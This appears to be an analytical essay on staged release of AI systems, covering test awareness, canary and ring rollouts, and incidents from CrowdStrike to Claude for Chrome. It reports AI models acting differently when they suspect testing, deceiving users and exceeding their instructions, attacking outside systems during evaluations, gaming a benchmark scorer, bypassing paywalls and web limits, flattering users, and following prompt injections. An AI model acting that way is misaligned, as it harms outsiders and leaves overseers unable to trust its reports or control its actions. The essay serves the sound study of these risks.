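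The simulated systems were also imperfect. A judge model shown a real transcript and an Astra replay mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, where a perfect imitation would score 50%. OpenAI's employees are an unusual group of users, and the company regards the results mainly as evidence about risk from its own internal use. The replay is good evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor on OpenAI's own coding work, but much weaker evidence of how often Astra will misbehave for everyone else.

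### Models that suspect they are being tested

A model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test. Running more tests doesn't help much, because the model may recognise those too.

Ordinary safety tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. For every kind of test, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, so the replays looked almost exactly like real use.

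Newer models often raise the possibility of a test unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives this figure in its account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model may consider the possibility without believing it, or believe it and still behave as usual. In the worst case, though, the model always behaves well when it suspects a test. Only 40 of 1,000 clean runs would then be informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 7%.

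Nobody knows how close this worst case is to the truth. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. Cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse the awareness made the model behave. That seems a fair criticism, because without knowing the direction of the effect, a reader can't tell whether the test results look too good or too bad.

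Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran into the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Because of this, and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

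In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, excluding every task where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested made little difference. Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring, but the check misses tasks where a model suspected a test without writing that down.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its situation isn't real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through their software supply chain. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm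 real people.

They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that the test isn't real. A developer that dismisses the behaviour as play-acting assumes the model can reliably tell tests from real situations, which Mythos 5 could not do.

A closed beta is therefore more likely than a laboratory test to show how the system will behave with later users. Its users have real work to do, and their conversations contain few of the cues by which a system can recognise a test. However, a closed beta covers far fewer situations than a general release.

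### GPT-6.1 Astra

Evidence from tests led OpenAI to drop its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

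Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and the other of whether it reported its actions honestly. OpenAI had expected to use the model in both ChatGPT and Codex.

Showing that a new model is worse than the old one takes much less data than showing that it is safe. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 test runs and the new one in 40 of 1,000. That gap is unlikely to be chance, so these 2,000 runs are enough to justify a delay. To show that a model misbehaves less than once in a million uses, the developer would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

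Suspicion of being tested could also have distorted OpenAI's results, perhaps by making the model more careless than it would have been with real users. But holding the model back by mistake would have meant losing or delaying a product, while releasing it, if the tests were right, would have given users of ChatGPT and Codex an assistant that exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done.

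## How fast problems are seen, and how fast a release can be undone

OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults while it could still cancel the launch. Other faults get through testing, and the harm they do depends partly on how long the developer takes to notice them, diagnose the cause, and withdraw or repair the release. With a larger audience, the developer notices a fault sooner, but the fault does more harm in each hour of diagnosis and repair.

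### A worked example

Suppose an assistant has a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 sessions. The developer notices it after 20 cases, then takes two days to find the cause and fix it.

| Release | Sessions a day | Time until 20 cases | Cases during the two-day repair | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 million | 3 minutes | 20,000 | 20,020 |
| 1% of traffic | 1 million | About 5 hours | 200 | 220 |
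| Closed beta | 5,000 | 40 days | 1 | 21 |

Let f be the share of sessions with the fault, N the number of sessions a day, k the number of cases the developer needs to notice it, and T the repair time in days. Noticing takes k/(fN) days, and the total number of cases is

k + f × N × T

The developer needs 20 cases to notice the fault whatever the size of the release, so a smaller audience reduces only the harm done during the repair. At 100,000 sessions a day, the fault causes 20 cases in the two days before anyone notices and 20 more in the two days of repair. Cutting traffic further, to 5,000 sessions a day, would prevent only 19 of those 40 cases, and the fault would go unnoticed for 40 days.

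A fast rollback limits harm much as a small audience does. If the developer can return everyone to the old version within an hour of noticing a problem, before knowing its cause, the full release causes about 440 cases instead of 20,000.

The figure of 20 cases could easily be wrong. If users report only one case in ten, the developer needs 200 cases, and the beta would take more than a year to produce them. If the fault is so serious that one report is enough, the beta reveals it after two days on average.

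### Canary releases

A canary release sends a change to a small share of users or traffic first and compares the results with those from the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests. If that version gets 5% of traffic, the overall error rate rises by only 1 percentage point. The problem is hard to see on a chart of the whole service but obvious when engineers plot the two versions separately.

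Small effects are harder to find, even with a comparison group. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, describe how Microsoft releases software and give a rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group:

n = 16σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of whatever the company is measuring, and d is the smallest difference it wants to detect. The formula gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

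Suppose users already complain about 1% of sessions, and the fault in the worked example raises that to 1.01%. Then σ² is about 0.0099 and d is 0.0001, so each group needs about 16 million sessions. A canary with 1 million sessions a day would take 16 days to reveal the fault instead of five hours. The five-hour figure holds only for a fault that people can recognise from individual reports, such as missing files, because complaints about an assistant that has become slightly worse look like the complaints users already make.

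### Widening a release by steps

Apple lets app developers release updates on a fixed schedule. According to Apple's *Release a version update in phases*, an update goes to a random 1% of users with automatic updates on the first day, then to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% on the following days. The developer can pause the schedule for up to 30 days in total, but otherwise the release widens every day, even if no one has looked at the results. Anyone can download the new version manually from the first day, so the schedule doesn't keep out attackers, though it does limit how many people run into a fault by accident.

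LinkedIn widens a release according to its results. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that its staff had been taking four steps of about six days each, and had waited almost as long at 5% of users as at 50%. Their replacement uses steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. At each step, an algorithm estimates the risk of moving to a larger share of users, q:

risk = relative change in a measure × share of users the change affects × q

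Suppose a new feature makes crashes 4% more common among the half of users who encounter it. The risk is 0.5% at a 25% release and 1% at a 50% release. If LinkedIn has set its limit at 0.6%, the algorithm recommends 25%. The formula sets a minimum value for both the share of users who encounter the feature and the share included in the release, so that a terrible effect on very few people still counts.

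Xu and colleagues replayed this method on 484 past experiments. It stopped 29% of them before they reached half of users. Nearly half of the stopped experiments had already reached the 25% step, so the smaller steps had missed many problems.

Keeping a release small for longer is a poor substitute for giving it to more users. At LinkedIn, a week at 10% of users gives more precise results than two weeks at 5%. Xia and colleagues found a likely reason at Microsoft, where extending a staff trial from one week to two added only about 20% more users. Most of the second week's data came from people already in the trial.

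Microsoft organises its steps as rings, each with its own audience and conditions for moving on:

| Ring | Users | Usual length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | People use the feature, and no serious fault worsens a key measure by more than about 10% |
| Other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | No serious fault of that size, and no drop in use |
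| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | The feature has its intended effect and no key measure gets worse |
| General users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | The benefits outweigh any losses |

In a 2018 sample of Microsoft Office releases, 35% of those in the two staff rings significantly changed a key measure, such as the crash rate. In 79% of those cases, the change showed up within three days. About 30% of releases in the two outside rings also changed a key measure, even though they had already passed the staff rings.

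### What triggers a halt

Microsoft's system alerts the team when a measure moves past a set threshold, and teams can set it to shut down a release automatically if the effect is extremely harmful. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes how Uber also monitors its releases continuously. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A team that tests for harm every hour at the 5% significance level gives a harmless change 168 chances a week to set one off. Uber uses a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence at each check and so keeps the overall rate of false alarms below 5%.

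The thresholds also depend on which mistake a company would rather make. In the early steps, LinkedIn accepts up to a 20% chance of widening a release whose risk is over the limit, but only a 1% chance of stopping one that is within it. If the data are still inconclusive after seven days, the algorithm recommends widening. LinkedIn justifies this by saying it can spot bad experiments quickly. The same rule would be bad for a model that might help someone make a weapon, because the harm could be done before anyone notices.

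An automatic halt also depends on measuring the right thing. Microsoft tested a new default layout for Word on Android phones. Most of the outside volunteers who commented said they liked it because it made editing easier. But usage data showed that engagement had risen only among people who edited documents, about 30% of the group, and had fallen among those who only read them. Microsoft redesigned the feature.

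### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the update hit an average of about 109,000 computers a minute. The withdrawal was quick, but it helped only computers that had not yet received the update. People had to repair many of the others by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the release, the number of Windows machines online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

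The update contained new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rules, which could refer to 21 pieces of data, and the software, which supplied only 20. When a rule referred to the twenty-first, the program read memory outside its limits and Windows crashed. The company had released four rules of this type since March without trouble, because none used the twenty-first item. It cited those successes as one of its reasons for trusting the new rules.

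CrowdStrike already staged its main software releases, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to the detection rules, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data and sent out quickly to keep up with new attacks. Google, by contrast, treats configuration changes as releases that need a canary, and finds that changes to programs or their configuration trigger most of its incidents.

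If CrowdStrike had sent the rules to 1% of those computers first, it would have put about 85,000 at risk. Even a few hundred would probably have been enough to reveal the fault, since it crashed machines so reliably. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a canary group and then through successive rings, with time to collect data at each. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

### Windows 10, October 2018

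Microsoft began releasing a major Windows 10 update on 2 October 2018 and paused it two days later because it was deleting people's files. As a precaution, Microsoft had at first offered the update only to people who clicked "check for updates". Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) put the rate of data loss at 1 in 10,000 installations, the same as in the worked example.

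The fault came from an attempt to fix another one. Windows lets people move folders such as Documents to a different drive, and some users who had done this complained that the previous update left an empty duplicate behind. Microsoft added code to delete the duplicates. The code also deleted the original folders, including any files left in them.

Early testers had found the file deletion problem. *Microsoft halts rollout of Windows 10 October 2018 Update* reports that a search of Microsoft's Feedback Hub turned up a report from three months earlier headed "Files deleted!!!!". Fortune (2018), citing Engadget, reported that Microsoft did not flag the issue because it seemed to affect only a few users.

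More testers might not have helped. Xia and colleagues put the number of Windows Insiders, the volunteers who try early versions, at over 1 million. If all of them had installed the update, about 100 would have lost files at the rate Microsoft later measured. Microsoft seems to have judged reports by how many people sent them, which is sensible for minor faults such as a misplaced button but not for permanent data loss. It has since let testers mark how severe a problem is, so that it can find serious faults that few people report.

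Microsoft gave a corrected version to Windows Insiders on 9 October. Microsoft's *Resuming the rollout of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018) announced the new release on 13 November, six weeks after the first release. Pausing the update had prevented further losses but could not restore the lost files, and Microsoft could not promise to recover them.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

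OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next few days:

- Friday 25 April: the update reached all users.
- Sunday 27 April: OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the problem.
- Monday 28 April: it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

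OpenAI took about three days to notice the fault and two more to withdraw the update. In the meantime, it reduced the harm by changing the prompt, without a full diagnosis of the fault.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results with those of the old one. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it decided to launch the update.

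A longer A/B test would probably not have changed that decision. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge the A/B test, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the test too. Widening the release more slowly would have reduced the number of people affected, but the ratings would still have looked good.

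In a harsher criticism, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's own specification for its models had an entire section on not being sycophantic. But the company's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI then said it would change that process. Problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It added tests for sycophancy and gave more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try the model and comment on it before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

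The decision 17 months later to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over deception is consistent with these promises. But it was an easier case, because OpenAI's evaluations had also found the problem.

### When diagnosis takes longest

Anthropic had more trouble with diagnosis in early 2026, when users complained that its coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the model's default amount of reasoning, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it told the model to keep its answers short, which made its code worse, and withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

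InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how the changes overlapped and affected different users, so the symptoms people reported varied widely with when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. To avoid this kind of confusion between overlapping changes, Google advises engineers to run only one canary at a time.

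The memory bug took Anthropic more than a week to track down. It occurred only in sessions idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it when staff tried to reproduce it. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public, to test every change to the system prompt more broadly, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

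Rolling back without a diagnosis would have been difficult, because by April the last version without any of the changes was more than a month old, and Anthropic did not yet know it needed to go back that far.

### Releases that cannot be undone

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers and decided each application individually. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan.

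Meta asked websites to remove copies of LLaMA, but people were sharing the files through BitTorrent, which has no central server to shut down. By mid-March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. A team at Stanford had also trained that model further, for less than $600, to make a chat assistant called Alpaca. Stanford soon took its public demo offline because of the cost and the model's errors, but this didn't affect the copies of LLaMA that other people already had.

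In the formula from the worked example, the repair time T then has no upper limit. The developer can publish a corrected version, and most ordinary users will probably switch to it. But someone who wants the fault, for example to get past the safeguards, will keep the old one. A correction therefore works fairly well for accidents but hardly at all for misuse.

Many developers now publish weights on purpose. Meta did so with Llama 2 in July 2023, and OpenAI did so with its gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the gpt-oss release for more safety tests, saying the company could not take the weights back. OpenAI also trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a hostile user could do with it.

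The best open-weight models are now some months behind the strongest hosted ones. Their developers can use that time to study how people have misused hosted models of similar ability, although this won't reveal faults specific to their own models. To find those, a developer can host its model for a while before publishing the weights, and fix the problems users discover. A hosted trial still doesn't test how the model holds up against an important attack, retraining it to remove its refusals, because only people who have the weights can do that freely.

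## Internal use, closed betas and waitlists

A developer's own staff are nearly always the first people to use a new model. They test it, write code with it and use it for office work, sometimes for months before anyone outside hears of it. Several incidents in 2026 harmed or affected outsiders who had no access to the model, even though staff look like a very safe audience because the company knows who they are and few of them want to attack the system.

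### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that it never meant to release. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and left off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

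OpenAI took a long time to realise what had happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives most of the dates, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the earliest one:

- 27 June: a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff on call traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network, and decided that the evaluation could continue.
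- 8 July: the main attack began. It peaked between 11 and 13 July.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: another internal alert went off. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

OpenAI identified its agents as the source 12 days after the main attack began and 23 days after the first warning. By then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI later conceded that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

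OpenAI's first explanation, in July, that the agents had been looking for the benchmark's answers also needed correcting. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to study the agents' records, found that the agents could already produce answers. They were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest work. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

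OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it isolated its test systems better and expanded monitoring. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 18 August that some of the largest planned training runs were still on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, and the pause helped delay GPT-6 Astra by some weeks.

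The formula that measures exposure by hostile users gives the wrong answer here, because there were none. The danger came from what the model could do, what it could reach and which safeguards were off. Internal testing can be riskier than public release in all three respects. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. It had also given some of the agents far more computing for reasoning than any customer could get.

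With the safeguards on, OpenAI's evaluation would have measured them instead of the model's skill. OpenAI therefore had to rely on containing and monitoring the agents, and both failed. In a later simulation based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model may avoid such targets only because the scenario looks like a trap.

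### Faults that no user reports

Some customers complain when a product does something wrong. An automated evaluation has no customers, so a fault recorded in its logs can go unnoticed until someone looks for it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during the company's own hacking evaluations. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in transcripts that the search had missed, and Anthropic did not discover it until August, about seven months later.

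Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, just under 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. In each incident, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. As at OpenAI, these runs lacked the safeguards that ship with the public models.

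A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of milder cases, which came from staff use as well as from tests. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

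The sensitive form was a police tip that Claude had made up, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Fortune reported that the Philadelphia police marked the tip as spam but called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

In another case, an employee was using Claude to collect public data for a statistics project. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) describes how the model found that an old version of a Georgia state website gave out access tokens to visitors. Without being asked, Claude requested one and used it to read vote totals that the state normally charges for. It did not reach individual voters' records or the registration system.

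Anthropic considers the real-world effects of these cases minimal, which seems fair for vote totals that anyone could have bought. The Georgia case also shows the value of staff use, because the employee had given Claude an ordinary job and a customer with a similar one could have met the same behaviour. Anthropic added measures to block such actions. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use.

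### What a closed beta limits

The next audience is often a closed beta, which is meant to limit how many people use a system, whereas vetting is meant to keep out untrustworthy people. If a beta has 1,000 places, a trustworthy person who applies after they are full has to wait, while a suspicious applicant who joined the queue early enough usually gets in. A vetted programme would admit the trustworthy applicant and reject the suspicious one, even if half its places were empty.

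As well as reducing the harm a fault does during repairs, a limit on numbers lets the developer's staff read a larger share of what users do and keeps demand within what the servers can handle. Three well-documented betas opened up at different speeds:

| System | Start | First users | Widening | End of the waitlist or pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 API | June 2020 | Developers who applied | Tens of thousands of developers by March 2021 | November 2021, after 17 months |
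| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | Up to 400 people, about half of them OpenAI staff | Up to 1,000 people a week from May; invitations to 1 million from July | September 2022, after almost 6 months |
| Claude for Chrome | August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers | All subscribers to the most expensive personal plan, Max, in November | December 2025, for all paying users, after almost 4 months |

### GPT-2 and the value of nine months

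GPT-2 is the best early case for judging what a developer gains by releasing a system slowly, though it was a staged release rather than a closed beta. OpenAI released the smaller versions first and held back the larger ones because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk.

Its four partner institutions each studied part of that problem. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to rate the credibility of machine-written news articles. The largest model's articles scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could recognise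 text from versions of GPT-2 retrained on a narrow subject.

The Cornell figures directly affected OpenAI's decision. It had already published the 774-million-parameter version, and the full model was only 0.19 points more convincing, so it concluded that publishing the full model would add little risk of deception. It had also built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time. Even a detector that accurate can wrongly flag more posts than it correctly catches if few posts are machine-written. If 1,000 of a website's 100,000 posts were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both human and machine text would catch 950 of them and wrongly flag 4,950 human-written posts.

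Other groups replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built a copy of the full model and would publish it. He decided not to after talking to OpenAI and others, and his copy turned out to be much weaker than the original. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published a full-sized replica built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

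Gokaslan and Cohen released their model about six months after OpenAI's announcement and eleven weeks before OpenAI published the original. Withholding the original for those last eleven weeks did little to restrict anyone able to use the replica. Gokaslan and Cohen argued that their work was easy to repeat and that researchers needed large models to learn to detect machine-written text.

OpenAI replied that even a temporary delay can be useful. The delay had given the public notice of what was coming and researchers time to work on detection. Some other developers had also followed OpenAI's example, including Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Leahy's change of mind gives this some support, since he chose not to publish a copy he believed to be complete.

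In November 2019 OpenAI said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2. The model's limited usefulness to criminals explains this more simply than the staged release does, because the public had already had a replica for eleven weeks without any known disaster. We can therefore learn a good deal from the case about how long a developer can keep a model secret, but very little about how much harm a delay prevents.

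### Who was really using GPT-3

Developers who wanted to use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API filled in a form about their plans, so OpenAI selected them partly by purpose as well as limiting their number. OpenAI also reviewed each application they built before they could release it to the public.

The limit was easy to get around. In July 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, wanted to fill a blog with text from GPT-3. He applied for access but, without waiting for an answer, found a doctoral student who already had it and was willing to run a script for him. One of the posts reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum, and MIT Technology Review reported that hardly anyone suspected a machine had written it.

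In October 2020, someone ran a Reddit bot that answered strangers' questions roughly once a minute for about a week. Its owner appears to have had no direct access to GPT-3. The bot took its text from Philosopher AI, a website another developer had built on the GPT-3 API, and stopped when that developer blocked it.

By March 2021, more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3, together producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI still had a waitlist, but it limited only the number of developers, not the number of people who used their applications. OpenAI had no direct relationship with most of those people.

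The most serious misuse that became public happened in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. In 2021 OpenAI found through monitoring that some players were using it to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI could not change the game itself, so it told the game's maker, Latitude, to act. Latitude hurriedly added a filter, which also blocked innocent text, and players were angry to learn that staff might read their private stories.

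OpenAI had expected political disinformation to be a leading danger, but in March 2022 it wrote that the misuse it had seen was broader and often more mundane. Common examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. This was probably the most valuable lesson of the beta, because employees would not have thought to test for much of this misuse. OpenAI may still have underestimated disinformation, since people running a skilled influence campaign try hard to look like ordinary customers.

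Before dropping the waitlist, OpenAI added a free filter that developers could use to catch unsafe text, clearer rules on permitted content, and versions of the model trained to follow instructions. It could find most of the problems behind these changes without a large number of users, but it needed some who wanted things that its staff did not.

### DALL·E 2 and the first 3 million images

OpenAI controlled both the DALL·E 2 model, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and the product people used to access it, so it could enforce a limit on the number of users. At first, it also asked users not to share realistic pictures of faces.

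By 18 May 2022 the early users had made over 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images people downloaded or shared as possible breaches of its rules, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags. At that rate, 3 million images would produce at most 1,500 flags and about 450 confirmed breaches, few enough for a small team to study one by one. In September OpenAI ended the waitlist, which let in users who had not promised to be careful. Users were by then making over 2 million images a day, and the same rate would have produced up to 1,000 flags a day.

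Early users in the beta also reported a problem besides misuse. The system relied on stereotypes, so a request for a chief executive mostly produced white men. On 18 July OpenAI introduced a change that made the people in pictures more varied unless the user specified otherwise. In its tests after the change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. On 20 July OpenAI began inviting a million people.

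Some users looked for the mechanism by asking for a person holding a sign without saying what was on it, and got signs with words such as "black" or "female". OpenAI had apparently been adding such words to people's requests. The trick did no harm, but the larger audience had quickly found something that OpenAI had not explained.

OpenAI also relaxed its rules in steps. It allowed users to share realistic faces in June, after improving its filters, and to edit photographs of real people in September. A developer can expand what users may do without adding more users, which makes it easier to tell which change caused a new problem.

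### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic piloted Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The pilot's risk was unusual because the likely attackers were outsiders rather than users. They could use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. In one of Anthropic's tests, an early version of Claude read an email saying that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and it deleted the user's email without asking.

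Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. Before the company added protections, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. It then had Claude ask permission before risky actions, blocked it from sites in categories such as financial services, and added classifiers to spot suspicious instructions. The success rate fell to 11.2%. On a smaller set of attacks designed for browsers, such as form fields hidden from people, the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

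All of these figures come from tests before the pilot, so the improvement did not result from the pilot with 1,000 subscribers. Anthropic wanted subscribers to try the extension because its own tests could not cover the variety of pages people visit and the attacks they meet there. It advised them not to use the extension on financial, legal and medical sites.

The programmer Simon Willison objected that an attack success rate of 11.2% was still catastrophic, and doubted that anyone could make such an extension safe. His objection was reasonable for a general release, but a pilot greatly limits how many people can be harmed. If one user in 100 meets a malicious page in a given month and 11.2% of the attacks work, there would be about one victim a month among 1,000 users and about 1,100 among a million.

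By the same calculation, the pilot has about a one in three chance of going a month without a successful attack. It might look even safer, since few criminals will bother to plant traps for a product with 1,000 users, though they have much more reason to once it has a million. A closed beta for this kind of product limits the number of victims but attracts too few attackers to test the defences properly.

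Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025, alongside the release of Claude Opus 4.5. It reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded in a harder test, in which the attacker adapted to the model's responses, and acknowledged that this was still a meaningful risk. The earlier rate of 11.2% came from an easier test, so the two are not directly comparable, but the harder test should have raised the rate. Anthropic opened the extension to all paying customers in December.

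### Enthusiasts, publicity and rivals

People who join a waitlist for an unfinished product tend to like technology and forgive its faults. They may also be more careful than later users. Anthropic widened this difference in its pilot by asking for people whose computers held nothing critical or sensitive, which excluded those whom a failure could harm most. This was responsible, but it made the results less representative.

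Developers can argue that enthusiasts are unusually good at finding a system's limits, and users of the GPT-3 beta did quickly produce things that OpenAI had not planned for. But enthusiasts are much less useful for learning how a system affects people who trust it too much or do not know that it can be wrong. A developer could correct for this by drawing names at random from the waitlist and reserving places for groups that rarely apply, though this would still miss people who never heard of the waitlist.

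A waitlist is also good advertising. Early users of DALL·E 2 widely shared its pictures on social media while most people could not try it, and OpenAI began charging for extra images the same week it announced a million invitations. Limited computing capacity is another ordinary reason for a waitlist. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were widening access gradually to learn, and both did change their products between stages.

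These motives can coexist, so asking what would have made the company stop is more useful than asking which motive it had. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced in advance a rate of misuse or successful attacks that would keep the beta closed. Without such a threshold, outsiders can see that a company learned something from its beta, but can't tell whether a bad result would have delayed the next stage or only changed the announcement.

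Rivals may also open their products to everyone while a careful developer is working through its waitlist. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, five weeks before OpenAI ended the DALL·E 2 waitlist. In October 2025, while Anthropic was running its Chrome pilot, Perplexity made its AI browser free worldwide and OpenAI launched its own. The best open-weight models are now only some months behind, so a beta as long as GPT-3's would probably outlast the developer's lead.

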